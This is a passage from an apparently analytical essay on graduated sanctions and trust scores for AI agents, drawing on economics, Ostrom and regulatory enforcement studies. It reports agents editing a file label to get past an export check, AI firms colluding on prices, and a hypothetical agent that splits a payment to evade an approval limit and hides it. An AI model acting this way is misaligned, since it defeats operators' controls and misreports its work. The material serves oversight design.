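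A 2013 mathematical model by Yoh Iwasa and Joung-Hun Lee suggests that graduated punishment is efficient when people differ from one another. To see why this could matter, suppose 100 agents have each committed a first violation. Eighty of their operators would fix the fault after a one-day suspension, and the other 20 only after a 30-day suspension, but the company can't tell which operators are which. If it suspended every agent for 30 days, it would lose 3,000 agent-days of work. If it suspended each agent for one day, and then for 30 days after a second violation, it would lose only 700 agent-days but allow 20 more violations.

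The gradual approach is better if a violation costs less than the value of 115 days of the agent's work. For an agent that saves the company $50 a day, that is $5,750, so the gradual approach is better for a $500 unauthorised payment but not for a $50,000 one.

The third kind of evidence is a computer simulation from Imperial College London in 2023. Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues, in *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions (Full)*, had 90 agents try to get through 60 levels, each guarded by an enemy. Agents that defeated an enemy together won equipment. An agent that broke the group's agreement, for example by hiding when it should have fought, could lose access to new equipment for a number of levels. This exclusion also weakened the group, since a poorly equipped agent is less use in the next fight. The researchers compared three rules for its length:

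- Under the fixed rule, every exclusion lasted equally long.
- Under the dynamic rule, the leader could add a level for unusually healthy agents and remove one for unusually weak agents.
- Under the graduated rule, each repeat offence made the exclusion one level longer, up to a maximum.

The fixed rule worked best with exclusions of four levels, where all three rules performed about equally well. The dynamic rule did best with shorter exclusions, and the graduated rule with longer ones. Blackledge and colleagues conclude that graduated sanctions are optimal, but their comparison supports this only for long exclusions.

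Even there, the graduated rule did well largely because agents rarely reached the maximum. An agent had to serve exclusions of one, two, three and four levels before it served a five-level one, and it could collect equipment in between. Raising the maximum from five to ten levels therefore made little difference. This helps a designer who doesn't know the right length, because a fixed exclusion that is too long does a lot of damage. But the result comes from 30 runs per setting of one invented game, in which excluding an agent directly hurts everyone else. A company that can easily replace a suspended agent has less to lose from a long suspension.

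### Economic arguments about first and repeat offences

In a 1970 article on law enforcement, the economist George Stigler argued that penalties should leave offenders with something to lose by committing a worse crime, which economists call marginal deterrence. If a thief would lose a hand for stealing either $5 or $5,000, the penalty gives him no reason to stop at $5. Stigler also saw little need for heavy penalties on first offenders, who may have offended almost by accident.

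Stigler's marginal deterrence is an argument against making the first penalty the maximum. If one small unauthorised payment takes the purchasing agent's score to the minimum, the score can't deter its operator from allowing a larger one. A sharp first fall is compatible with the argument if it leaves room for further falls.

Ariel Rubinstein gave a reason to be lenient towards offenders with a good record. In his 1979 model, the authorities can't tell accidents from deliberate offences, but they can compare a person's whole record with the normal rate of accidents. They punish only people whose records are too bad to be plausibly explained by chance.

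A simple rule of this kind would allow an agent up to three standard deviations more violations than the average from accidents alone. If honest agents violate on 1% of orders, the rule would allow 3 violations in 100 orders, 19 in 1,000 and 129 in 10,000. The allowed rate falls from 3% to 1.3%, so a deliberate offender can't pass its violations off as accidents for long. The purchasing agent would escape punishment for its one violation in 21 orders, but a newcomer that violated on its first order would not. The rule is affordable only if each violation does little damage. At $500 each, three unauthorised payments would cost more than the $1,000 that 100 orders save.

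Winand Emons reached the opposite conclusion about first offences. *A note on the optimal punishment for repeat offenders* (2003) models offenders who have limited wealth and at most two chances to offend, and a state that wants to deter them with as little policing as possible. A larger penalty for the first conviction leaves less money to take after the second. Emons found that the first penalty should take all the offender's wealth and that the penalty should fall with repetition.

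Suppose an operator has posted a $1,000 deposit and the company detects half of all violations. The table shows the average penalty under three ways of dividing the deposit.

| First and second penalty | Average penalty for one violation | Average penalty for two violations |
|---|---|---|
| $100, then $900 | $50 | $300 |
| $500, then $500 | $250 | $500 |
| $1,000, then $0 | $500 | $750 |

The large first penalty deters more than a large second one because many offenders are never caught twice, so they never face the second. This is the best economic argument for a sharp response to a first violation. The weakness of such a response is that the operator then has nothing left to lose, so the company would also have to remove the agent's payment rights. The argument also assumes that every violation is deliberate. In a 2007 paper, Emons added accidental offences and found that penalties should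 still fall with repetition if the gain from offending is small, but rise if it is large.

### When early defections still pay

The prisoner's dilemma in *From Firms to Computation* shows how a mild first sanction can fail to deter. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect, and their choices determine how many years each spends in jail. If both cooperate, each gets one year, and if both defect, each gets two. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other gets three years. Defecting therefore saves a player one year, whatever the other player does.

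The graduated penalty adds λk years to a defector's sentence, where k is the number of earlier defections by that player and λ sets the severity. Defecting pays as long as λk is below one. If λ is 0.3, the figures are:

| Earlier defections | Penalty in years | Years saved by defecting again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

A player can therefore gain from the first four defections, saving 2.2 years in total if the partner keeps cooperating. If both players defect four times, they each get 9.8 years instead of the four they would get by cooperating. A higher λ reduces the number of profitable defections, but no value of λ deters the first one, because its penalty is always zero.

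Under this rule alone, a player that plans ahead can take the four profitable defections and cooperate from then on, because the count of past defections only matters if the player defects again. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee what *From Firms to Computation* suggests, that agents that plan ahead will avoid building up penalties even when the first penalties are small. Fear of retaliation by the other player could prevent the early defections, but that deterrent is separate from the rule. If the count also fades over time, as the paper suggests it might, some defections become profitable again.

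The penalty for the first defection would have to exceed one year to deter it. The Japanese villages could keep the fine lower because they also confiscated the illegal harvest, which removed the gain. A low fine works less well if many offenders escape. If a village caught only half of them, the fine would have to be at least as large as the value of the harvest.

### Whether Ostrom's work supports a sharp fall in trust

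Graduated sanctions and asymmetric trust decay both use a record of past violations, and in both, penalties can be heavier for serious violations. But Ostrom's principle describes penalties that start small and grow, while many trust scores fall most at the first violation and less at each later one. Her principle is therefore poor support for a rule under which trust falls sharply.

The next table shows this for the purchasing agent's Beta score with a penalty weight of 10, starting from 20 clean orders. The last column gives the fines for taking manure at Raalterwoold.

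| Violation | Score afterwards | Fall in score | Fine in guilders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.656 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Second | 0.500 | 0.16 | 6 |
| Third | 0.404 | 0.10 | 12 |
| Fourth | 0.339 | 0.07 | 12 |

Separating the trust score from the sanction is a reasonable way to reconcile asymmetric trust decay with graduated sanctions. The score is an estimate and should fall as far as the evidence warrants, but the sanction is a decision about what to do, and can start small even when the score has fallen a lot. Ostrom's account allows for this separation, since she expects a first offender to lose some reputation for reliability as well as pay a small fine.

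But Ostrom gives no reason to think this loss is large. She writes that when someone who usually complies breaks a rule under severe pressure, it "confirms what everyone already knows", which is that committed people sometimes give in to temptation. Such a violation is weak evidence of dishonesty, so the case for a sharp fall in trust has to rest on the Bayesian calculation instead. Ostrom's work supports remembering violations, responding in proportion and escalating when they are repeated.

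### When the score sets the sanction automatically

Separating the estimate from the sanction works only if something other than the score decides the sanction. In many agent systems, the score controls access directly. Suppose the purchasing agent's Beta score, multiplied by 1,000, determines its place in the four rings that mosiddi describes. After 20 clean orders, it has a score of 955 and full system access. The first violation lowers the score to 656, so the agent loses both full access and its elevated tools. The second and third violations don't change its access, because the score stays above 400. The fourth puts it in the sandbox. The agent therefore loses the most access at the first violation, when the case for leniency is strongest.

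A lower penalty weight would soften the first step, but it would make the score a worse estimate if a first violation is strong evidence. A designer could instead limit how many rings an agent can lose at once. The agent would then keep some access that its score no longer justifies, which is acceptable for reading files but dangerous for payments.

Using the score mainly to set the amount of checking avoids much of this conflict. After one violation, the manager could review every payment while leaving the agent's other permissions alone. This would protect the company as soon as the score fell, and the sanction could still start with a warning to the operator. The villagers of Shiwa did something similar when they increased their patrols during the drought. The extra checking would take up the manager's time, and could take a lot of it if many agents needed close checking at once.

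Some violations are too damaging for checking to be enough. The purchasing agent's risk after its unauthorised payment was above the limit calculated earlier, so the manager should suspend its payment rights as a precaution until the risk comes back down, even though this was a first offence. A sanction, by contrast, should end when the operator has paid the fine or the agent has served its suspension. The operator loses the same business whether a suspension is a precaution or a sanction, so the manager should count time under the precaution towards any later suspension. Otherwise an agent whose first offence deserved only a warning could lose weeks of work before the mild sanction began.

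## Building a sanctions ladder for AI agents

A sanctions ladder is an ordered list of penalties, from a warning to exclusion, with conditions for moving up and down. Before using one, a manager has to decide whether an agent deserves a penalty at all. Suppose the purchasing agent's log shows a $500 payment that nobody seems to have approved. The manager could work through six steps:

1. Confirm the event by checking the log against the company's own approval records.
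2. Classify the cause as a malfunction, manipulation by an outsider, or rule-breaking by the agent.
3. Contain the risk, for example by suspending the agent's payment rights.
4. Choose a sanction if the agent broke a rule.
5. Notify the operator of the event, the evidence and the repair that the agent needs.
6. Restore the agent's permissions once it meets conditions that the manager set in advance.

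The third step often has to come first. Suspending payment rights takes seconds, while finding out what happened may take days.

### Confirming and classifying an event

To confirm a violation, the manager needs a record that the agent can't change. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested AI models that had to get work done on a confidential file. A specialist inside the organisation could do it, but an outside specialist offered a higher payoff, and the file could go outside only with permission. In one version, software checked the file's current label before letting it out. An ordinary edit could change that label, and in 22 of the 96 episodes with this loophole, the model changed the label and sent the file out. Software that checked the original restriction let nothing out in the same 96 situations. DeepSeek V3.2 caused 18 of the 22 leaks,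 while two of the four models never used the loophole. The purchasing agent's manager should likewise ignore a note in the agent's own files saying that someone approved the payment.

The evidence may be weak at first. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) suggest closer scrutiny after a low-confidence flag, limits on communication after a medium-confidence finding, and sanctions only after a high-confidence finding.

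Classifying the cause is harder. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a protocol for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. It distinguishes broken agents from hostile ones by the pattern of their errors. Random errors, such as wrong formats and duplicate submissions, suggest a malfunction, while a consistent bias suggests hostile intent. If the purchasing agent overpaid suppliers at random, the manager would suspect a malfunction, but if it always overpaid the same supplier, the manager would suspect hostile intent.

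This test can mislead because a bug can be consistent, such as when an agent always misreads one supplier's invoices. A hijacked agent may also follow an attacker's instructions as consistently as a dishonest agent pursues its own plan. The manager therefore has to read the emails and stored memory the agent was working from.

The choice of sanction also depends on past conduct. Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues (2016), in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, imagine three neighbours who agree to sell their solar power together for a higher price. Mary's panels fail because she skipped the recommended servicing, and the group loses that price. The others might do nothing, since Mary has always been conscientious. Or they might ask her to service the panels, trust her less, demand compensation or warn other people. All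 of these are reasonable responses to the same broken agreement, so a ladder with one fixed penalty for each rule would leave out information the manager needs.

### Containment and punishment

The manager can contain an agent on suspicion alone to limit further damage, and the containment can be severe if the possible loss is large. Punishment responds to fault and goes on the agent's record, where it affects later penalties, so it should wait for evidence about what happened and why.

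Johnson separates the two with a quarantine for broken agents. A quarantined agent's votes carry less weight and its contributions go into a low-priority review queue, but the quarantine doesn't count towards heavier sanctions. An operator can start one by reporting a fault, which gives operators a reason to report faults early. They might also be tempted to call every violation a fault, so the quarantine has a time limit. If the operator hasn't repaired the agent by then, it moves to the ordinary ladder.

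Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* shows how easily software can mix the two up. By default, its monitor quarantines an agent for 15 minutes after more than 100 tool calls in a minute, 20 failed calls in a row, or 10 attempts to use something off limits. One of the tutorial's sample programs then records the quarantine as a policy violation, which lowers the agent's trust score. If an outside payment service broke down and 20 calls failed in a row, the purchasing agent would lose trust for someone else's fault. The quarantine also ends after 15 minutes whether or not anyone has looked into the cause. This may interrupt a runaway loop, but it won't help with a hijacked agent.

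Containment can be much narrower than a quarantine. In Abdullah X's main experiment, the software that checked the original restriction blocked forbidden actions in 51 of 384 episodes and then let the model try something else. The model finished the task safely in 44 of those 51 episodes. Overall, models completed 95.6% of tasks within the rules, compared with 86.5% when nothing restricted them. The manager could refuse one payment and let the agent continue with its other orders. The attempt should still go on the log, since an agent that keeps trying forbidden payments is a risk even if none of them succeed.

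### Sanctions for agents that keep no memory

A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent knows about it, remembers it and changes its behaviour as a result. Johnson points out that many agents keep no memory between interactions. The purchasing agent could receive a warning on Monday and start work on Tuesday without remembering it.

Some software does learn from penalties. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation of pricing algorithms in which collusion fell close to zero as the penalty rose. Those algorithms adjusted their strategy in response to each result, but the language model behind a purchasing agent usually stays the same between orders.

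For an agent without memory, software has to enforce the sanction. Johnson's ladder starts with warnings, followed by limits on how often an agent can act, suspended privileges, and finally a ban. Every sanction above a warning works even if the agent has forgotten why it was sanctioned. Limiting its rate of activity, for example, slows any harm it does.

Operators have memories and can repair their agents. Johnson's protocol notifies the operator at the higher levels of the ladder, so that the operator can pause the agent, fix the problem and resume. Notifying the operator from the first warning would be better, because a warning sent only to an agent without memory has no effect. The manager can also make up for the agent's lack of memory by adding its current status to its instructions at the start of every session. Johnson's protocol instead provides a status page that agents and operators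 can consult, but an agent may not check it.

Johnson's simulation did not test the ladder, because no agent committed enough violations within 50 rounds to trigger even the lowest sanction. The simulation ran 100 agents of seven types, including honest, broken and malicious ones, for 500 rounds, with 30 runs for each of two populations. Switching the sanctions off changed none of the results, including the reported false positive rates for sanctions of 3.3% in one population and 6.8% in the other. Those rates therefore can't describe penalties that agents actually received.

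Giving agents with poor records less weight in votes limited the damage instead. When Johnson removed this weighting, the share of accepted entries that were good fell by 3.2 percentage points in the milder population and 6.9 in the harsher one. Automatically reducing an unreliable agent's influence can therefore help even if nobody imposes a formal sanction.

### A market with warnings, fines and suspensions

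Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a working sanctions ladder in *Institutional AI*. In their experiment, two AI models ran rival firms that could each make the same two products. Every round, the firms chose how much of each product to make, and higher total output of a product lowered its price. The models couldn't talk to each other, but they could still collude if each specialised in one product and left the other to its rival.

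The researchers wrote the ladder as a "governance graph", a public list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. Ordinary software with no AI model checked for signs of collusion and applied the penalties.

| State | Trigger | Cost to the firm | Way back to good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | None | None | – |
| Warning | Signs of collusion in output or market shares | None | Expires after a set time |
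| Fined | The signs continue | 35%, then 75%, then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | Clean rounds, or credits for clean rounds |
| Suspended | Coordination lasts long enough | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | Expires after a set time |

A firm earns one credit for two clean rounds and can use it to lower its fine by one level. It gets no relief while a market is too concentrated. In a market with two firms, that means one has more than about 77% of sales.

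The rising fines are meant to outweigh the gain from colluding. Even a firm fined 35% every round would benefit from collusion that raised its profits by more than 54%. A 75% fine would deter collusion unless it quadrupled profits.

The researchers compared this system with a market that had no rules and with one where the firms' instructions banned collusion but nobody enforced the ban. They used three AI models in six pairings, with 90 runs under each condition, and rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

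| | No rules | Written ban only | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Collusion fell in all six pairings under the governance graph. Most of the sanctions were fines, the middle rung of the ladder. The software issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, so a warning was often not enough to end the behaviour. It imposed only 12 suspensions and withheld 244 others because the coordination hadn't lasted long enough.

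This is good evidence that enforcement can change what AI agents do, but weaker evidence about ladders in particular. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not compare rising fines with a flat fine, so the experiment can't show that starting mildly helped. The researchers also rated collusion using some of the same measures that the software used to detect it, so firms that learned to avoid detection would get a better rating even if they had found another way to keep prices high.

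The firms also had advantages that many agents lack. They kept notes from round to round and received a notice each round listing their status, any fine, the steps to recovery and the other firm's status. No version of the experiment had the notices without the fines, so the notices may account for part of the effect.

Although the written ban failed, Abdullah X found that a written rule worked very well. With no rule, models sent the confidential file out improperly in 46 of 384 episodes. A short rule reduced this to 27, and a detailed one reduced it to zero, with no model attempting it. One likely reason for the difference is that Abdullah X's models could ask for permission and still earn 9 points instead of 10, while the firms in the market had to give up a profitable strategy. A manager should therefore write clear rules and offer an easy legitimate route before relying on penalties,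 and expect to need enforcement where obeying means giving up a lot.

### What to take away, and whom to take it from

Idowu and colleagues sort sanctions for AI agents into three kinds. A platform can lower an agent's score or reward, remove a capability such as a tool or shared memory, or restrict whom the agent may deal with. The third kind ranges from limiting the agent to low-value business, to removing it temporarily, to banning it permanently. For the purchasing agent, removing a capability is usually the best sanction, because the agent can still compare prices after losing its payment rights.

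They also list several limits on sanctions, starting with attribution. Investigators can trace a human cartel to particular people's decisions, but they may not be able to tell which part of an AI system produced a harmful result, or whether anyone intended it. If the purchasing agent paid an invoice because a second agent wrongly reported it as approved, the manager could contain both agents immediately but should sanction neither until the logs show where the error began.

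Another limit is whitewashing, since a developer could change a sanctioned model by 1% and release it as a new one to escape the penalty. Finally, heavy penalties can make agents too cautious to cooperate when it would be useful. A purchasing agent whose instructions emphasise past penalties might ask for approval on every order, and the company would lose most of its benefit.

### How existing systems demote and promote agents

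*SAFEFLOW* and Microsoft's toolkit handle demotion in nearly opposite ways. *SAFEFLOW* gives both agents and information a numbered level, with 0 for the most trusted agents and the most sensitive information. An agent can see information at its own level or any higher number. If it mishandles any of that information, it immediately moves to the level numbered one higher than the information's. An agent at level 1 drops to level 2 if it mishandles level-1 information, but to level 5 if it mishandles level-4 information.

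So the agent loses more access for mishandling less sensitive information. This makes sense as containment, because an agent that can't safely handle routine information shouldn't see secrets. But it would be perverse as punishment, since the less serious violation would bring the heavier penalty.

Promotion is much slower. To rise by one level, an agent's Beta score over its last 100 operations must exceed a threshold, such as 0.98. If all operations count equally and agents can be promoted with fewer than 100, a newcomer would need 49 clean orders, and the purchasing agent would need 78 more after its unauthorised payment. But *SAFEFLOW* gives less weight to operations that involve less sensitive information. If each clean operation had a weight below 0.48, even 100 in a row would leave the score below 0.98, and a demoted agent could never return. A designer should check that an agent with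 a perfect record can climb back from the lowest level.

Microsoft's toolkit scores agents out of 1,000 and sorts them into five tiers. The lowest is "untrusted", below 200, followed by "probationary", from 200 to 399, and the highest is "verified partner", at 900 or more. New agents start in the "standard" tier. By default, the software revokes an agent's access when its score falls below 300, so the "untrusted" tier is nearly useless as a sanction.

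The score in this part of the toolkit is a weighted average of five components: policy compliance (25%), security (25%), output quality (20%), resource efficiency (15%) and cooperation with other agents (15%). The latest event makes up 10% of the component it affects. A success raises both compliance and quality, while a failure lowers only quality, because an agent can fail without breaking a rule. If every component starts at half its maximum, a newcomer gains 22.5 points from a success and loses only 10 from a failure, which is the reverse of asymmetric trust decay.

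The averaging can also hide persistent rule-breaking. Under the same assumption, the purchasing agent would have 698 points after 20 clean orders. If a policy violation affected only the compliance component, the unauthorised payment would lower its score by about 23 points. Even if the agent then broke a policy on every order, its score would never fall below about 460, so the software would never revoke the agent. Confirmed violations should therefore move an agent up the ladder directly, whatever its average score.

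### A ladder for the purchasing agent

The ladder below applies to violations that the manager has confirmed and classified as rule-breaking. These include honest errors of judgement and attempts at forbidden payments that the software blocks. A malfunction or an outside attack doesn't count if the operator repairs the agent within seven days.

| Rung | Trigger | What the agent loses | Duration | Condition for return |
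|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning to the operator | First violation | Nothing | 50 orders | No further violation |
| 2. Approval | Second violation within 50 orders | The right to pay without approval | At least 20 orders | 20 clean orders and a repair by the operator |
| 3. No payments | Third violation within 50 orders, or any attempt to evade a control | All payment rights, though it can still compare prices and prepare orders | 7 days | Passes a test on the kind of order that went wrong, then moves to rung 2 |
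| 4. Suspension | Fourth violation within 50 orders, or a second evasion | All work | 30 days | An independent reviewer accepts the repair, then the agent takes the same test and moves to rung 2 |
| 5. Exclusion | Evasion together with concealment, or any violation within 50 orders of a suspension | All access | Permanent | None, though the operator may offer a different agent, which inherits the record and needs a deposit |

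The manager can restrict the agent further as a precaution at any point. Time under such a restriction counts towards a later suspension, and the stricter limit applies when the two overlap.

The window of 50 orders separates honest agents from dishonest ones fairly well. At the earlier violation rates of 1% for honest agents and 20% for dishonest ones, and ignoring the effect of the penalties, about 9% of honest agents would commit two or more violations within 50 orders. Only 0.2% would commit four or more, compared with more than 99% of dishonest agents. An agent that spaced out its violations could stay on the first rung indefinitely, so the manager should also keep a permanent count.

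A newcomer would start with the same limits as an agent on rung 2, because the manager would want to supervise the newcomer's first 14 orders before letting it pay alone. An agent with only a warning therefore ranks above a newcomer once any precaution ends, while an agent on rung 3 or higher ranks below a newcomer. On this ladder, the strong claim holds for agents that keep breaking rules or evade controls, but not for those that make one honest mistake.

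Suppose the purchasing agent makes a single error after 20 clean orders, paying the $500 invoice because it misread an email as an approval. The manager suspends its payment rights the same day. The company's records show that nobody approved the payment, but the agent listed it openly in its report and didn't try to get around any control. The operator receives a warning and changes the instructions so that only an entry in the approval system counts as approval. The agent then passes a test with similarly ambiguous emails. The manager restores its payment rights after eight clean orders under supervision, the number calculated earlier. The warning lapses after 50 clean orders.

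Now suppose the agent repeatedly commits small violations. It pays $20 over an agreed price limit on its 25th and 40th orders, and tries to do so again on its 50th. If each order saves $10, letting the agent pay is worthwhile unless it overpays on more than half its orders, so the manager doesn't need to contain it. The manager warns the agent after the first overpayment. After the second, the agent needs the manager's approval for every payment. The manager refuses the third overpayment, but the attempt still counts as a violation, so the agent loses its payment rights for seven days.

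The company has lost only $40 by then. If the agent normally saves the company $50 a day, the suspension could cost up to $350, which is worthwhile only if it gets the operator to fix a fault that remained after two milder sanctions. Because the damage is so small, the manager could reasonably end the suspension as soon as the agent passes its test.

Finally, suppose the agent commits one grave violation after 200 clean orders. It lacks approval for a $50,000 payment, so it splits the sum into 11 payments below a $5,000 limit and leaves them out of its report. The manager stops all the agent's work, suspends payments by its other copies, and saves its memory and logs before anyone restarts it. The manager should do all of this within the hour, without waiting to learn the cause.

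The sanction then depends on the investigation. If a supplier's email contained hidden instructions to split the payment, an outsider manipulated the agent, and the ladder doesn't apply as long as the operator closes that route in time. A clean replica could start on rung 2 after passing a test. If nothing in the agent's emails, memory or instructions explains the payments, the agent evaded a control and hid the evasion, and the manager should exclude it permanently. Its 200 clean orders are no defence, since a strategic cheat would have the same record. If the manager can't establish the cause, the original agent should stay out of work without a sanction on its record, and any replica should handle only sums that the company can afford to lose.

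## Applying graduated sanctions to companies and other institutions

A manager can exclude a purchasing agent and buy another, but a regulator that closes a nursing home has to find beds for the residents, and one that closes a power station may leave a city short of electricity. Companies can also fight a penalty in court or lobby against the law behind it. These difficulties give regulators strong reasons to start with mild sanctions, but they also give companies less reason to believe that severe ones will follow.

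### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite proposed the best-known sanctions ladder for companies. They drew it as a pyramid because a regulator should use the lower steps far more often than the upper ones. In their example, the regulator starts with persuasion. If the company keeps refusing to comply, the regulator moves to a warning letter, then civil fines, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown, and finally the permanent loss of its licence. Once the company complies, the regulator goes back to persuasion.

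The political scientist John Scholz had already reached a similar rule by modelling regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The regulator cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes the company until it complies again. This makes compliance profitable for a company that expects to deal with the regulator many times, but it doesn't work for one that expects to do so only once and can cheat and leave.

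Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes supported the same conclusion for a different reason. Many managers wanted both to make money and to act responsibly. Treating them as cheats from the start made them resentful, but relying only on persuasion let the real cheats take advantage. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked on US price controls in the Second World War, that about 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible.

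Intermediate sanctions matter because a regulator with only one drastic sanction can rarely use it. If a regulator can only punish a broadcaster by taking it off the air, the broadcaster can safely assume that most violations will go unpunished. Rising penalties also discourage a company from delaying compliance while it negotiates a better deal.

Forgiveness here eases the sanction but leaves the record intact. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow a maxim from the political theorist Robert Goodin, "Forgive but never forget". A regulator could begin the next inspection with persuasion while still checking the company more closely than one with a clean history. Separating the estimate of trustworthiness from the sanction in this way also reconciles asymmetric trust decay with Ostrom's principle.

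Ayres and Braithwaite also claim that a harsher sanction at the top of the pyramid leads to more cooperation at the bottom. Their evidence is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian agencies found that some had enormous powers they hardly ever used, such as the central bank's power to take over other banks. But the study couldn't measure whether these agencies achieved their goals, and a regulator too close to its industry would also leave its powers unused. Braithwaite (2014), in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, later narrowed the claim because violence at the top of a pyramid can be counterproductive.

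### Capture, inconsistency and size

Persuasion requires inspectors and managers to work together, which gives the company a chance to win the inspector over. Critics call this capture. Reiss (2014) notes that the literature blames capture for lax enforcement, weak rules and illicit benefits to industry, but argues that the label obscures the advantages of a close relationship. Braithwaite saw one of these advantages during inspections, when directors of nursing would take the inspector aside to point out a problem that head office had refused to pay to fix. Inspectors who arrived as tough enforcers learned much less, so friendliness helps inspectors gather evidence even though it might weaken enforcement.

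Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is "tripartism", which gives citizens' groups a formal role alongside the regulator and the company. For example, a trade union might monitor safety in a mine. Braithwaite's online summary of the theory, *Responsive regulation*, argues that without a third party, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power". *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that the proposal underestimates how subtly interest groups exert influence. A company also has reason to capture a union or charity that has power over it, so a regulator shouldn't rely on just one such group.

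Regulators using the pyramid can also treat similar violations differently. If two companies spill the same chemical, the one that apologises may get a warning while the one that argues gets a fine. This may be the right way to secure compliance, but it relies heavily on the inspector's judgement. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that the pyramid appeals to practitioners partly because it endorses the professional autonomy they want.

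Publishing fixed conditions for each step, as in the purchasing agent's ladder, would make treatment more consistent but reduce the regulator's bargaining power somewhat. Ayres and Braithwaite see an advantage in a company being unsure which sanctions the regulator can really use, since the regulator can then bluff.

The hardest problem is sanctioning large companies. A company that supplies an essential service knows that the regulator can't easily revoke its licence, so the threat of revocation at the top of the pyramid may not deter it. The regulator can respond by restricting one activity instead of the whole company, or by prosecuting the managers responsible. Braithwaite also proposes "networked escalation" for poor countries whose governments are too weak to act alone against powerful corporations, in which the regulator gradually brings in other organisations to add pressure.

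### Escalation in US air-pollution enforcement

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) provides the strongest quantitative evidence for escalating penalties on companies. It examines how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state counterparts enforced air-pollution law from 2007 to 2013, using data on 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting sectors.

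A plant that breaks the rules becomes a violator and stays one until it has resolved every outstanding violation. Regulators can move a plant with especially serious or repeated violations to "high priority violator" status, which brings more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs. To leave that status, the plant must resolve all its violations, including minor ones that would not have led to it. The table gives quarterly averages by status.

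| Status | Chance of an inspection | Average fine | Chance of a new violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | 0.3% |
| Ordinary violator | 23.4% | $610 | 3.2% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 9.3% |

In one case, a Texas oil refinery with only minor violations on its record closed a valve that should have stayed open, and a pipeline leaked benzene. The refinery became a high priority violator. When it had another minor release the next year, the regulator doubled the fine. The refinery stopped being a high priority violator in 2013, after two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

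As this case suggests, the status isn't only for repeat offenders. Based on the figures in Blundell and colleagues, roughly three in four plants entering it had been in compliance the quarter before. Sanctions for small violations start mild, but a serious first violation can bring a sharp response.

Blundell and colleagues built a model to find out what escalation achieves. In it, each violating plant decides every quarter whether to invest in pollution control, which costs money now but lowers the expected cost of later fines and inspections. They used the records to estimate how regulators behave, then worked out which costs would best explain when plants invested. The model allowed these costs to differ between plants. For the most common type, which made up 44% of plants, an investment was as costly as a $450,000 fine, and a quarter in high priority status was as costly as a $5,600 fine,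 not counting any actual fines and inspections that quarter.

They then simulated other ways of setting fines. The table gives averages per plant per quarter.

| Policy | Fines | Pollution damage | Plants in high priority status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current escalation | $320 | $1.53 million | 1.4% |
| Same fines for all violators, total fines unchanged | $320 | $4.04 million | 30.8% |
| Same fines for all violators, damage unchanged | $1,980 | $1.53 million | 2.8% |
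| Fines doubled for high priority violators | $360 | $1.48 million | 1.0% |

Without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and keeping damage at its current level would require 519% more in fines. Escalation works in the model partly because plants that can fix a problem cheaply do so while fines are low, so the threat of high priority status is mainly needed for the rest. For the same reason, a one-day first suspension was enough for most operators in the earlier example of 100 agents.

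Raising the top fines would add little, since doubling them for high-priority violators would reduce pollution damage by only 3.3%. The current system already fines these violators about 13 times as much as ordinary violators, although their pollution does only 1.7 times as much damage.

The $4.04 million figure has a standard error of $1.19 million, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger than 164%. The simulations without escalation also removed the other drawbacks of high priority status, such as bad publicity, but kept its more frequent inspections, so they don't isolate the effect of fines or remove every form of escalation. The data also mostly omit small improvements in how plants operate, which may respond to penalties too.

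Escalation gets a lot of compliance from a small amount of punishment, so the case for it also depends on fines being hard for the regulator to impose. Bankruptcy law, legal caps and political pressure all limit what the EPA can charge. If it could fine violators for the full harm they caused, damage would fall by 14%, but the average fine would be $55,240, or 173 times the current level.

### Scoring the plant and its owner

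Texas goes further by keeping one compliance score for each plant and another for the company that owns it. Leisten and Vreugdenhil (2026), in *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*, studied 7,379 plants under the state's water-pollution and hazardous-waste rules. A plant with a clean record scores zero, and violations raise the score. The owner's score is a weighted average across its plants. Both scores affect how often regulators inspect a plant and how much it pays for a violation.

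They simulated increasing the inspection budget enough to raise the average chance of an inspection by 10 percentage points. For owners of several plants, assigning the extra inspections by each plant's own score reduced estimated harm by 55% compared with ignoring the scores, while assigning them by the owner's score reduced it by 76%. Most of this gain came from deterrence, because a violation at one plant now led to more inspections at all the owner's other plants. This supports holding an operator of AI agents responsible for all of them.

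A weakness of the average is that an owner with one bad plant could halve its score by buying a clean plant of equal weight, without fixing the bad one.

Texas also gives older violations less weight. A violation loses 25% of its weight after two years, 50% after three, 75% after four, and all of it after five. According to Leisten and Vreugdenhil, a slightly longer memory would improve deterrence, but a much longer one would weaken it, because a plant's current conduct would barely change its score.

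### Cruise and Waymo

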